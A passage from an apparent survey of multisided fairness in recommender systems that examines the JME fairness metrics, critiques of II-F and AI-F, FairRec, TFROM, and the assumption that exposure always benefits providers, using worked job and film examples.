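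The sizes of the six scores are hard to compare. With equal weights and groups of equal size, merging individuals into groups never raises a score, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. With groups of unequal size, merging can raise it. Suppose one of ten jobs is at a minority-owned firm, and a job seeker gets 0.18 too much exposure to that job and 0.02 too little to each of the other nine. II-F is 0.0036, but IG-F is 0.0164, because IG-F gives the single job as much weight as the other nine together. An evaluator may want this if the small group is vulnerable, but it means that a higher IG-F than II-F is not in itself evidence of bias against a group.

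### Splitting a score into disparity and relevance

Wu and colleagues extend Diaz and colleagues' split between unequal exposure and relevance to all six metrics, measuring both parts from random exposure. Let a be system exposure minus random exposure, and b target exposure minus random exposure. The gap is then a − b, and its square is

(a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b².

The mean of a² is the disparity, which is zero for a system that ranks completely at random. The mean of 2ab is the relevance, which is high if the system raises the same items above random exposure as the target does. The mean of b² does not depend on the system, so II-F is disparity minus relevance plus a constant.

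Diaz and colleagues' version of II-F's disparity used the exposures themselves instead of their distance from random exposure. Wu and colleagues state without proof that both versions rank systems in the same order. This holds because the exposures in a list of fixed length add up to the same total for each user, whatever the order of the items, so subtracting the same random exposure from every item changes every system's disparity by the same amount.

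In the example with four candidates and four jobs, target exposure equals random exposure, so b is zero and the whole score is disparity. The same happens whenever an evaluator uses random exposure as the target for a group metric, as Wu and colleagues suggest doing when the relevance labels are biased. GG-F then contains no information about relevance.

For the group metrics, the paper's relevance formulas do not follow from this expansion. The square of a group's average gap expands as before, but a and b are now group averages, so the relevance part must be twice the product of the two averages. The printed formulas instead multiply a and b for each user and item, average the products, double the average and square the result.

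A small example shows the difference. Suppose a site shows a job seeker one of four jobs at a time. Two of the jobs are high-paid and two are low-paid, and one of each suits the job seeker. The target exposure is 0.5 for each suitable job and 0 for the others. If the site meets this target, IG-F is zero. Each pay group has an average exposure of 0.25 under the system, under the target and under random ranking, so the disparity and the constant are also zero. The relevance must then be zero too, but the printed formula gives 0.0156 for it.

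Squaring also removes the sign. If both high-paid jobs suit the job seeker and the low-paid ones do not, a site that shows only the high-paid jobs has a relevance of 0.125 for IG-F, and a site that shows only the low-paid ones has −0.125. The printed formula gives 0.0156 for both, so it cannot distinguish the best site from the worst. This error does not affect the six metrics or the formulas for disparity, but it casts doubt on any result for the relevance part of the five group and all-user metrics, unless the code that Wu and colleagues released uses the correct product.

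### Randomising film recommendations

Wu and colleagues tested the metrics on MovieLens1M, a public data set of film ratings with 6,040 users and 3,706 films. They grouped the users by gender or age and the films by genre. They took each user's top 100 films from existing recommenders that produce a fixed ranking, then reordered them with varying degrees of randomness.

Wu and colleagues generated the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which fills a list from the top. At each step it draws one of the remaining films with a probability proportional to exp(score/β), where the score is the recommender's estimate of relevance and a larger β makes the draw more random. If one film scores a point higher than another, the odds that it ranks above the other are about 3,000 to 1 at β = 1/8, 2.7 to 1 at β = 1, and 1.13 to 1 at β = 8. They varied β between 1/8 and 8, drew 100 rankings per user at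 each level, and computed exposure with a patience parameter of 0.8.

All six scores tended to fall as β rose and the rankings became more random, which means fairer recommendations by every metric. Disparity and relevance also fell. The fixed rankings had the highest relevance and the highest disparity, and no level of randomness combined high relevance with low disparity. Wu and colleagues rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1, so these results show the direction of the changes but not their size. Even the most random setting only shuffled the 100 films that the recommender had already picked for each user, so other films gained no exposure.

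They then plotted relevance against disparity for five recommenders and computed the area under each curve. A larger area means the recommender keeps more relevance at a given level of disparity.

| Recommender | II-F | IG-F | GI-F | GG-F | AI-F | AG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPRMF | 0.633 | 0.477 | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.271 | 0.281 |
| LDA | 0.566 | 0.409 | 0.284 | 0.316 | 0.269 | 0.312 |
| PureSVD | 0.583 | 0.410 | 0.292 | 0.303 | 0.276 | 0.294 |
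| SLIM | 0.641 | 0.465 | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.261 | 0.275 |
| WRMF | 0.600 | 0.477 | 0.314 | 0.319 | 0.296 | 0.314 |

SLIM has the best trade-off for II-F and the worst for GI-F, GG-F, AI-F and AG-F. WRMF is best on those four but only third on II-F. A company that chose its recommender by II-F alone would pick the one that does worst on most of the other metrics. However, every column except the first depends on the doubtful relevance formulas, and some differences are tiny, such as BPRMF's lead of 0.0005 over WRMF on IG-F.

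The correlations between the six metrics are better evidence that the metrics measure different things, because each correlation can be computed from the scores without the split. Wu and colleagues scored 15 recommenders at seven levels of randomness, which gave 105 systems. For each pair of metrics they computed Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 if both metrics rank the systems in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. II-F typically had a low correlation with the other five.

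GG-F and AG-F were strongly correlated, more so when the users were grouped by gender than by age. With only a few large groups, each group's average is close to the average over all users. If an evaluator splits the users into many small groups, GG-F should move towards IG-F instead. The strong correlation in this data set suggests that the recommenders in the test made similar errors for men and women. It does not make GG-F redundant, because site 5 in the job example has an AG-F of zero but a GG-F of 0.0625.

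### Training on II-F and GG-F together

A recommender can also learn to reduce these scores directly. Most training methods make many small changes to the scores a model gives items, based on how each change affects the error. This effect can't be measured when a random ranking is drawn by sorting, because a small change in an item's score has no effect until two items swap places.

Wu and colleagues used a method from Diaz and colleagues to avoid the problem. They added random noise to the scores before sorting, which produces the same distribution of rankings as the Plackett-Luce model. They then replaced each item's rank with a smooth approximation, based on how far its score is above or below each of the other items' scores. They computed exposure from these smooth ranks, averaged it over 100 sampled rankings, and compared the average with the target.

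The quantity to minimise was

II-F + α · GG-F,

where α sets how much weight group fairness gets. GG-F would not be enough alone. A model could give women the right amount of exposure to each genre and still recommend the wrong films to every one of them. II-F supplies the information about which films suit which user.

The experiments used a simple matrix factorisation model, which represents each user and each film by a list of 64 numbers, trained on MovieLens1M and the smaller MovieLens100K. They tested α at 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Raising α from 0 to 1 reduced GG-F significantly on both data sets (p < 0.01). II-F rose slightly and NDCG, a standard score for ranking quality, fell slightly over the top 50 films, but neither loss was statistically significant.

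This shows that a recommender can reduce unfairness between groups without giving up much accuracy, at least at first. The lack of a significant loss in accuracy is weaker evidence than the significant gain in fairness, because a test at the 1 percent level will miss many small losses. The result also covers only one kind of model and one pair of metrics, and Wu and colleagues did not report a similar experiment with GI-F or AI-F.

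### From film genres to jobs

Wu and colleagues chose MovieLens because it has the group information their metrics need for both users and items. But the groups of films do not correspond to the groups of jobs in their examples, which can be ordered by pay. A woman who sees only low-paid jobs may lose income, but a user does not lose income by seeing more comedies than thrillers. If men and women see different genres, it may be because their tastes differ, and both may be happy with what they see.

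The films' genres also do not identify who made them, so the experiments do not test whether the metrics detect under-exposure of a disadvantaged group of providers, such as minority-owned firms. Exposure also has different consequences for jobs than for films, because a vacancy usually goes to one applicant, while a film can have any number of viewers. Recommending a job to more women therefore also changes the chances of the men who apply.

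The target exposures are also a problem. In MovieLens, they come from films that users found and rated. On a job site, targets based on clicks can include the effects of past discrimination, and GG-F could be zero if the site exactly reproduced that pattern. The small loss of accuracy in the film experiment also does not predict the loss on such a site, because accuracy there would be measured against the same clicks. Wu and colleagues say that the choice of groups should draw on the history of discrimination in the field, such as unequal pay by gender and race.

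### Later tests of II-F and AI-F

Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2024) later examined two of the six metrics, II-F and AI-F, more closely. In *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, they compared these two with seven other measures that also combine fairness to individual items with relevance. They used data on music, beauty products, short videos and films. For each data set they ran four recommenders, with and without a step that moves rarely shown items up the list, and scored the top ten recommendations.

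The nine measures often ranked different recommenders best. II-F and two others mostly agreed with measures of relevance alone, with a Kendall's τ between 0.57 and 1. AI-F's correlations were between −0.64 and 0 with the relevance measures, but between 0.5 and 1 with almost all the measures of only how evenly exposure is spread. Rampisela and colleagues concluded that none of the nine reliably accounts for both relevance and fairness. Each correlation was computed from only eight systems per data set, but the pattern for II-F and AI-F was consistent.

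II-F agrees with relevance largely because of how the test was designed. Each user got one fixed list of ten items. With a patience parameter of 0.8, the squared exposures in every list add up to 2.75, so the disparity part of II-F is the same for every system and only the relevance part can differ. Diaz and colleagues designed the metric for systems that randomise their rankings, where disparity does vary. The test does not show how II-F behaves for those systems. AI-F adds up exposure across users before squaring, so even with fixed lists it can distinguish a system that shows everyone the same ten items from one that shows different items to different people.

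The second problem is that both metrics produce scores in a narrow range near zero. On the music data, two systems differed by about 0.16 in NDCG and 0.14 in a measure of how evenly they spread exposure, but by no more than 0.001 in II-F or AI-F. Rampisela and colleagues also built an artificial data set with 1,000 users and 10,000 items. At first, every user got the same ten items, which were irrelevant to all but one user. The researchers then gradually replaced these items with relevant ones that no other user received. The ordinary measures of relevance and fairness moved from about the worst possible score to the best, while II-F and AI-F stayed below 0.0015 throughout. On the metrics' nominal scale from 0 to 1, even the starting recommendations would look almost perfectly fair.

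II-F divides by the number of items, so very different lists can get scores that look almost the same. Suppose ten of 10,000 items are relevant to a user. If the user gets ten irrelevant items instead, which is as bad as possible, the squared gaps add up to about 4.7, and dividing by 10,000 gives an II-F of 0.0005. A list of the ten relevant items, which is as good as a fixed list can be, gives 0.00008. The scores are this close because the other 9,980 items have no gap in either case.

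In most settings, II-F also cannot reach 0 or 1, the ends of its scale. The thesis gives an example with a catalogue of three items and lists of two. If only the third item suits the users and they never see it, the gaps are 1, 0.8 and −1, and II-F is 0.88, not 1. If two items suit them and the list shows both in a fixed order, each item's exposure is 0.1 away from its target of 0.9, and II-F is 0.007, not 0. Alternating the order over two rounds reduces II-F to 0.

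The thesis corrects II-F by rescaling it for each user, so that the fairest possible fixed list scores 0 and the least fair scores 1. This works for single lists whose items are either relevant or irrelevant. The correction changed the scores on the four real data sets as follows.

| Data set | II-F as first defined | II-F after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Music (Lastfm) | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.739 to 0.901 |
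| Beauty products (Amazon) | 0.006 | 0.989 to 0.998 |
| Short videos (QK-video) | 0.001 | 0.964 to 0.992 |
| Films (MovieLens10M) | below 0.0005 | 0.828 to 0.908 |

After rescaling, recommendations that had looked almost perfectly fair scored close to the worst possible value. These scores probably overstate the problem, because an item counts as relevant only if the user interacted with it in the test data. Recommending a good film that the user has not rated therefore counts as a mistake. II-F still agreed with relevance after rescaling. On all four data sets, the system with the best rescaled II-F also had the best NDCG.

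The thesis could not correct AI-F in the same way. AI-F combines exposure across users, and nobody has found a general formula for the recommendations that produce its best or worst score. Trying every combination is possible for three items but not for thousands.

Missing labels can also make a system look fairer than it is. When the thesis marked up to ten items per user from outside the recommended list as relevant, the rescaled II-F generally got worse. The original II-F and AI-F changed by less than 0.001, but this reflects their narrow range rather than stability.

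Rampisela and colleagues recommend measuring relevance and fairness to individual items separately. To compare the two results, the thesis computes the best combinations of relevance and fairness that the test data allow, then scores each system by its distance from a chosen point on that curve, such as the midpoint. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026), which covers this kind of evaluation, still lists II-F and AI-F among the measures that combine the two aspects.

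These tests did not include IG-F, GI-F, GG-F or AG-F, and according to the thesis, no study has stress-tested measures that cover several stakeholders at once. The narrow range is probably at least as serious a problem for the metrics that group items. With a patience parameter of 0.8, a user gives about 5 units of exposure in total to a long list. If a genre has 200 films and the user gives it one unit too much, the average gap per film is 0.005, and its square is 0.000025. The score is close to zero even though a fifth of the user's attention has gone to the wrong genre, so a low GG-F on its own is not evidence that a system is fair. GG-F can still show which of two systems is fairer on the same data if the evaluator reports enough decimal places or rescales the results, as Wu and colleagues did in their plots.

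## Being fair to users and providers at the same time

JME fairness concerns which groups of users see which groups of items. A second family of multisided methods has the simpler aim of giving every provider a fair amount of exposure and every user relevant recommendations, or at least ensuring that no user loses more relevance than others do. These methods add up a provider's exposure over all users, regardless of their group.

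Site 5 in the earlier job example, where men see only high-paid jobs and women only low-paid ones, would pass both tests despite its high GG-F. All its jobs get the same total exposure, and all its candidates get equally relevant results. The second family still has a practical advantage because most of its methods produce actual lists, so researchers can measure how much users lose when providers are treated fairly.

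### How FairRec works

Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *FairRec*, treat recommendation as a problem of dividing goods. They aim to give each provider a minimum exposure, which they compare to a minimum wage. The method assumes one item per provider and counts every place in a list as one unit of exposure. If m users each get a list of k items, there are m·k places, so the highest minimum that all n providers can have is m·k/n, rounded down.

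For users, FairRec limits envy. A user envies another if the other's list would suit her better than her own. Some envy is unavoidable when two people want the last copy of an item, so FairRec permits envy only if removing one item from the other person's list would eliminate it.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Make as many copies of each item as the minimum requires.
2. Put the users in any order and let them take turns. Each user gets the most relevant item that still has copies and is not yet on that user's list.
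3. Stop when the copies run out, or when the user whose turn it is already has every item that is left.
4. Fill any empty places with each user's most relevant remaining items, without a limit on copies.

Suppose four firms each advertise one job on a site, and the site shows two of these jobs to each of four job seekers. That makes eight places, enough to guarantee each firm at least two. The table gives the relevance of each job, the list each job seeker would get by relevance alone, and the list each would get from FairRec if the job seekers choose in numerical order.

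| Job seeker | A | B | C | D | By relevance alone | FairRec | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A, B | A, B | 100% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | A, B | A, C | 94% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | A, B | B, D | 87% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | A, C | C, D | 71% |

By relevance alone, firms A, B, C and D appear 4, 3, 1 and 0 times. With FairRec, job seekers 1 and 2 take the two copies of A in the first round, job seeker 3 takes B and job seeker 4 takes C. In the second round, job seeker 1 takes B, job seeker 2 takes C, and job seekers 3 and 4 take D, so every firm appears twice.

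Total relevance falls 12 percent, from 6.5 to 5.7. No lists that meet the minimum could have a higher total, because 5.7 is the sum of each firm's two highest scores. But the loss is uneven, and job seeker 4 would much prefer job seeker 2's list, which is worth 1.7 to job seeker 4, to their own, which is worth 1.2. FairRec allows this because without A, job seeker 2's list would be worth only 0.8 to job seeker 4. If the four chose in reverse order, job seeker 4 would lose nothing and job seeker 1 would drop to 71 percent. A site that prioritized the worst-off user could keep everyone at 76 percent or above, with a total of 5.6.

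A lower minimum reduces relevance much less here. If each firm needs only one place, FairRec's only change is to replace B with D on job seeker 3's list, and total relevance falls by 1.5 percent.

### What FairRec guarantees

Taking turns limits envy between users. A user never envies someone who chooses later, because she chooses before them in every round. If she chooses after someone else, her pick in each round is at least as good for her as that person's pick in the next round, so only that person's first pick can make her envious.

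The guarantee for providers is weaker than a minimum wage. Every provider gets at least one place, but Patro and colleagues prove the full minimum only for n − k of them, which is two of the four firms in the example. The others can fall short because the turns can end early. Suppose job seeker 4 had taken D in the first round and job seeker 3 had taken C in the second. The only copy left for job seeker 4 would be a second copy of D, so the place would go to another firm and D would appear only once. *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022), which extends the work, gives the same bound. The shortfall matters little when lists are short and the catalogue is large. With 855 providers and lists of 20, at least 835 get the full minimum.

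Those numbers come from one of Patro and colleagues' tests, which used 11,172 Google Local users and 855 businesses in and around Manhattan. They scored relevance in two ways, by average rating divided by distance and with a standard model trained on past ratings. A second data set had 1,892 Last.fm listeners and 17,632 artists. When every user got the 20 most relevant items, the less exposed half of the providers received 32 or 5 percent of all exposure on the Google data, depending on the relevance scores used, and 11 percent on Last.fm. FairRec made exposure far more equal and kept users' average relevance almost as high. Always recommending the least exposed items also equalized exposure, but it reduced relevance much more.

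These tests were stricter than the minimum-wage comparison implies. Patro and colleagues reject uniform exposure because it could hurt quality and discourage competition between providers. Yet with lists of 20 on the Google data, the highest possible minimum is 261 places per business. Guaranteeing that minimum to all 855 businesses takes 223,155 of the 223,440 places, leaving only 285 for the more popular ones. The average loss was at most about 20 percent of a provider's earlier exposure, but this average counts every provider that gained exposure as having lost nothing. In the job example, the same average would be 21 percent, although firm A loses half of its exposure.

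FairRec also does not account for position. With a patience parameter of 0.8, 261 appearances in twentieth place bring less exposure than four in first place.

### Position, larger providers and income over time

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2021) designed *TFROM* to fix two of these limitations. It weights exposure by position, using the logarithmic formula, and allows a provider to have many items. The site first calculates an exposure quota for each provider, proportional either to the number of the provider's items (the catalogue baseline) or to those items' total predicted ratings (a relevance baseline).

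TFROM then fills first place on every user's list, then second place, and so on. Each user gets the best remaining item whose provider would stay within its quota. If no such item remains, the place stays empty until the end, when it goes to an item from the provider with the least exposure. In a second version, for users who arrive one at a time, the empty places go to the user's favourites instead.

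For users, the aim is for every list to keep the same share of its original quality, measured by NDCG. Wu, Cao and colleagues want the users who have lost the least quality so far to lose more at the next position. Their published algorithm seems to do the opposite, because the users with the best lists so far choose first at each position, and those who choose later find that more providers have already reached their quota.

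They tested TFROM on three data sets:

- Flights between Shanghai and Seoul, with 3,814 customers of the travel company Ctrip and 6,006 kinds of ticket.
- Google Local reviews from California, with 3,335 users and 4,927 businesses.
- Amazon clothing and jewellery, with 1,851 users and 7,538 items.

In most cases users lost less than 10 percent of recommendation quality, though the relevance-based quota reduced quality much more when lists were short. FairRec was less fair when several items belonged to one provider. However, the Amazon data did not identify sellers, so the providers there were random bundles of 1 to 100 items. The tests also showed a weakness in judging fairness to users by equal quality, because a method that always picked the least exposed provider scored well, mainly because everyone's recommendations were poor.

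An earlier study of taxis balanced income instead of exposure. *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets* (Sühr, Biega and colleagues, 2019) analysed 231,268 jobs and 1,462 drivers from one month of 2016 in a major Asian city. The company always sent the nearest free taxi. Drivers greatly outnumbered passengers, and the lower-earning half of the drivers got 28 percent of the income. Sühr and colleagues proposed balancing income over weeks or months, so that a driver who earns little one day can catch up later. The goals they studied were equal income for every driver and equal income per hour of availability.

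Suppose a passenger wants to travel 10 km. The nearest driver is 1 km away, and a driver who has earned little is 3 km away. Sühr and colleagues subtract the distance to the passenger from the paid distance, so the ride is worth 9 km to the first driver and 7 km to the second. Sending the second driver narrows the income gap, but the passenger waits longer and the drivers together earn less.

In the experiments, waiting times rose by no more than Sühr and colleagues considered reasonable. Some simple attempts at fairness reduced both total income and equality. The data did not identify passengers, so the study could not show whether the same people kept waiting longer.

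### How much provider fairness costs users

These studies suggest that a platform can be much fairer to providers while making recommendations only slightly worse for users. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) explains when this should be true. In its model, each user gets one recommendation. If half of the users love one item and half love another, the platform can give everyone their favourite, and each item gets half the recommendations. If everyone loves the first item and hardly anyone wants the second, recommending the second item 30 percent of the time makes recommendations about 30 percent less relevant to users. For two groups with opposite tastes, Greenwood and colleagues prove that being fair to providers reduces relevance for the worst-off user least when the groups are equally large.

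Greenwood and colleagues then built a trial recommender for computer science preprints on arXiv and repeatedly sampled 200 papers and 500 researchers. When the worst-off paper was given up to 90 percent of the best outcome that all papers could have at once, the worst-off researcher lost fairly little on average. The loss rose steeply beyond 90 percent and was larger among researchers with similar interests. They therefore advise platforms to balance exposure across all users together instead of within each subgroup.

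Most sites show more than one item at a time. Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, tested lists of 1, 5 and 10 items on MovieLens, Amazon reviews and simulated data. They chose the best lists for users that still gave every provider a set fraction of the highest minimum all providers could receive. With one recommendation per user, raising this fraction barely harmed users. With ten, guaranteeing the full minimum reduced average relevance by 15 to 25 percent. They suggest that the losses add up because each extra place already goes to a less relevant item, and because users often share the same favourites.

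For single recommendations, the Amazon result is more informative than the MovieLens one. MovieLens has 943 users and 1,680 films, so if the test used all of them, one recommendation per user could not reach every film. The highest possible minimum per film was then zero, and meeting it could not reduce relevance. The Amazon data have 10,000 users and 10,000 items, so the full minimum requires each item to go to exactly one user, and relevance still hardly fell.

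List length can't be the whole explanation either, since FairRec's losses were small with lists of up to 20. The two studies used different data and relevance scores, and Seputis and colleagues did not compare their results with existing methods such as FairRec or account for position. Still, their result is enough to reject the general claim that users lose nothing from provider fairness. Users are likely to lose little when their tastes vary and the minimum is well below the highest possible one, as with the minimum of one place per firm in the job example.

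Platforms may also benefit. In simulations with limited stock, moderate minimums often increased the share of goods sold, because popular items sold out less quickly. Seputis and colleagues also found gains in the value of sales, but they assumed that less popular items were worth more.

### Which users pay

An average loss of 15 percent could mean that everyone loses 15 percent or that a few people get useless lists. Seputis and colleagues grouped users by their interests, such as favourite film genres. When they optimized average relevance or the relevance of the worst-off individual, disadvantaged groups got 20 to 40 percent less relevance than advantaged ones. They reduced these gaps by minimizing the average loss among the worst-off groups. In several tests they counted only the worst 5 percent of groups, which amounts to protecting the single worst-off group because there were at most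 18 groups.

Users with flexible tastes are another group who may lose more. In *Who Pays?* (2022), Farastu, Mattei and Burke point out that this gives people a reason to hide their flexibility. In the job example, a site that wants to give firm D one place with the smallest total loss to users will put it on job seeker 3's list, where it replaces B and job seeker 3 loses 0.1. If job seeker 3 pretends to have no interest in D, the site will put D on the list of job seeker 1 or 2, who will lose 0.4, four times what job seeker 3 would have lost.

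A platform that knows nothing about a new user may estimate that person's tastes by averaging everyone else's. The average contains no strong likes or dislikes, so the new user appears flexible and therefore suitable for receiving unpopular items. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a fairness constraint can turn a moderate loss from such misjudged tastes into an almost total one. However, when they hid the histories of 10 percent of the researchers in the preprint test, the constraint made little difference, because the worst-off of these researchers already had very poor recommendations without the constraint.

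*Shuffling a Few Stalls in a Crowded Bazaar* (2024), a three-page paper on search engines, warns that research on fair ranking has mostly dealt with the providers of documents and may overlook how search engines fit into the lives of protected groups of searchers. The same loss of relevance can do more harm to a job seeker who relies on one site than to someone who also hears about jobs from former colleagues. FairRec and TFROM cannot measure this difference, because they compare each user's list only with other possible lists on the same site. The argument is a reason to collect data on how disadvantaged people search, but it does not establish that they are harmed more.

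Some users may accept less relevant recommendations for the sake of fairness to providers. In interviews for *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), very few users had ever thought about this kind of fairness, but many considered it important after a short discussion. Most were still unsure how it would affect their own recommendations, so their approval is weak evidence of how much relevance they would give up.

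### Reviewers as a further side

On sites such as Yelp, reviewers also compete for attention, though they are neither users looking for something nor providers. *R-Fairness* (Balzotti, Firmani and colleagues, 2025) studies groups of reviewers, whose influence depends on two rankings at once. A review is most visible when it is near the top of the reviews for a restaurant that is near the top of the search results.

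The main measure divides a group's exposure by the exposure it would get if its reviews ranked above all the others. Suppose a restaurant has four reviews and a group wrote the second and fourth. With the logarithmic formula, the group's exposure is 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06. If its reviews were in the top two places, its exposure would be 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the group scores 1.06 / 1.63 = 0.65. If the restaurant is second in the search results, this score is multiplied by 0.63, which gives 0.41. The group's result for the whole search is the average of these weighted scores over the restaurants it reviewed.

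Balzotti and colleagues applied several such measures to about 7 million Yelp reviews and 800,000 Amazon reviews. On both sites, a group's treatment varied widely from item to item. Amazon's order was close to a ranking by the votes reviews had received from other people, while Yelp's was not. When the researchers sorted the same 71 Italian restaurants in Santa Barbara in turn by price, distance, stars and number of reviews, the groups' scores changed each time, and sometimes two groups swapped places.

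Balzotti and colleagues also found that groups who wrote more of the reviews generally got more exposure, and concluded that platforms should give less active groups more of a voice. The measure explains part of this pattern, because a group that wrote every review would automatically score 1. The results for gender are weaker still, because the researchers used software to guess Amazon reviewers' gender from their usernames, and it could not do so for nearly half of the reviews.

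### What people in hiring consider fair

All these methods start from definitions that researchers chose. For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) instead interviewed 40 people involved in recruitment through Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency where Kaya works: 10 recruiters, 16 other employees, 9 job seekers and 5 representatives of employers. The agency's system recommends CVs to recruiters, who then invite candidates to apply. The recruiters are therefore the users and the job seekers are the providers, while employers depend on the recruiters' choices.

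Most interviewees described fairness as fairness to individuals, meaning that qualified candidates should have the same chance regardless of age, gender or origin. Kaya and Bogers accordingly defined fairness as all qualified candidates for a job being equally likely to come to a recruiter's attention. A fixed ranking cannot achieve this. One employee described picking 30 qualified people from the top of the list, while equally qualified people on the second page got no offer.

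The interviewees' answers changed when they judged a list of 20 recommended candidates. Many now wanted to compare groups, typically by checking whether the share of women on the list matched the share among qualified candidates. This comparison is close to a relevance baseline. One job seeker noted that a shortlist of nurses with equal numbers of men and women would over-represent men. Nearly half the job seekers wanted diverse lists, but only one interviewee fully supported equal quotas. Kaya and Bogers warn that qualifications may themselves reflect past inequality.

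The interviewees also disagreed about what counts as a qualification. An employee at the agency and an employer included fitting in with the company's culture, but some job seekers wanted recruiters to consider only whether a candidate could do the job. Two sales managers thought that small firms should reach the same candidates as large ones. Only one of the 40 interviewees mentioned both candidates and companies when defining fairness.

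It may be impossible to satisfy users and providers fully at the same time. FairRec assumes that providers want as much exposure as possible and don't care who sees them, but in hiring, employers and candidates each have preferences about the other. *Two-Sided Matching Meets Fair Division* covers such cases and proves that guaranteeing both sides a minimum share can conflict with limiting envy on both sides, even if both guarantees are only approximate.

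The interviews were few and all concerned one agency, and Kaya and Bogers have not yet measured its recommendations against these definitions. The interviewees did raise concerns that exposure metrics leave out. Three job seekers wanted feedback from employers after a rejection. One recruiter said that fairness also meant not wasting candidates' time with jobs they would never get an interview for. By that standard, a system that contacts more candidates can be less fair to them.

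## The assumption that all attention is beneficial

The recruiter who worried about wasting candidates' time was questioning something that most research on fair ranking takes for granted, namely that people gain from being seen. Researchers seldom spell this out, but many of their methods rely on an argument like this:

1. A higher position brings more attention.
2. Attention benefits the provider.
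3. More attention is never worse than less.
4. Each unit of attention is worth the same, whoever looks, whoever appears and whenever it happens.
5. A fair distribution of exposure is therefore a fair distribution of benefit.

The benefit to item d is Σ v(u, d) · E(u, d), summed over all users u, where E is exposure as before and v is the value to the provider of one unit of exposure to that user. The second and third premises mean that v is positive, or at least never negative. The fourth premise makes v a single constant, so benefit is exposure multiplied by that constant and the conclusion follows. If v differs between two firms, equal exposure gives them unequal benefit. The formula also treats the thousandth view as worth as much as the first.

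Premises 2 to 4 matter when a researcher infers from a measured gap in exposure that somebody has lost income or an opportunity. Measuring exposure alone does not require them.

### Three forms of the assumption

Fairness methods make the assumption in stronger and weaker forms. In the strongest form, benefit always rises with exposure. FairRec, for example, assumes that providers want as much exposure as they can get.

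Rules that recognize only under-exposure as grounds for complaint reflect a weaker version of this assumption. Under a guaranteed minimum, for example, a provider can complain about receiving less exposure than the minimum but not about receiving far more.

Diaz and colleagues' metric and the six JME metrics square the gap between actual and target exposure, so they penalise an excess as much as a shortfall. They don't measure whether the exposure is good or bad for anyone. The table applies all three to an item with a target, or a guaranteed minimum, of 0.5.

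| Exposure | Benefit, if it rises with exposure | Complaint under a minimum of 0.5 | Squared gap from a target of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | yes | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | no | 0.09 |

Not all of the literature treats more exposure as better, since rules that make exposure proportional to relevance also rule out an excess. But a penalty for over-exposure need not reflect any concern for the over-exposed item. A list has a fixed amount of exposure, so an excess for one item means a shortfall for others. A researcher who thinks all attention is welcome therefore has good reason to penalise both over-exposure and under-exposure.

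The target metrics also misrank outcomes for an item that would be better off unseen. If its target is 0.5, hiding it completely gives a squared gap of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.09 for showing it too often. An evaluator could set the target to zero, but would first have to know that the exposure was unwanted. Evaluators usually set targets from relevance or random exposure, neither of which provides that information.

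### What happens after a ranking

Two years after FairRec, Patro, Porcaro and other colleagues (2022) argued in *Fair ranking*, a critical review, that much of the field, including equity of attention and fairness of exposure, relies too heavily on position. They gave several small examples in which exposure is exactly equal but the outcome is not.

In one example, a site for temporary work shows three workers to each of two employers. The first place gets 0.6 of an employer's attention, the second 0.3 and the third 0.1. Workers A, B and C belong to a red group, and D, E and F to a blue group. The first employer sees A, D and E, in that order, and the second sees F, B and C, so each group has a total exposure of 1. But the second employer discriminates against the blue group, skips F, and gives B and C the attention due to first and second place. The red group then gets 1.5 units of actual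 attention and the blue group 0.4.

The site could almost fix this by showing the first employer D, E, A instead, which would give the red group 1.0 and the blue group 0.9. But the blue group would then have three times the red group's exposure by position (1.5 against 0.5), and an auditor who looked only at exposure would report discrimination against the red group. The second employer's prejudice would also change the list shown to the first employer, who has done nothing wrong.

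How often this happens is an empirical question. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues cite a survey-based study by Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, which found that the effectiveness of fair ranking in online hiring depended substantially on the job description and the candidates' profiles.

The value of exposure also depends on its timing. Suppose two news agencies, A and B, publish equally good articles on the same event at the same moment. A news site puts A's article first and B's second, with exposures of 0.6 and 0.4, and later swaps them. Both articles get a total exposure of 1, but interest has halved by the time of the swap because many readers already know the story. Weighted by interest, A gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and B gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the site tossed a coin for the order each time, both would average 0.75.

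This is a problem for any method that makes up for lost exposure later, as Biega and colleagues' method does. Later exposure works reasonably well for a flat that is available all year, but it does little for an employer whose vacancy has closed. An early loss of exposure can also compound, because an item's first clicks raise its estimated relevance and therefore its later positions.

Even the first premise, that position determines attention, is only partly true. In another of the review's examples, an online shop recommends five products equally often, so each starts with 20 percent of the exposure. One visitor in five then follows a link from the product's page to one of two "similar items". The two products linked from all four other products' pages end up with 24 percent each, while the one linked from none ends up with 16 percent. An evaluator who measured only the main recommendations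 would miss this difference.

These examples are all invented. They prove that fair exposure does not guarantee a fair outcome, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the gap on a real site.

### When fair exposure leaves an item worse off than chance

In *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, Saito and Joachims distinguish exposure from benefit by defining an item's impact as the expected number of users who see it and find it relevant. In the formula above, v(u, d) is then the relevance of item d to user u. Impact can also measure bookings or revenue, if the site knows their value.

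Their counterexample has two users and two items. Treated as job seekers and openings, it looks like this, with each number giving the probability that the job suits the person:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Job seeker 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
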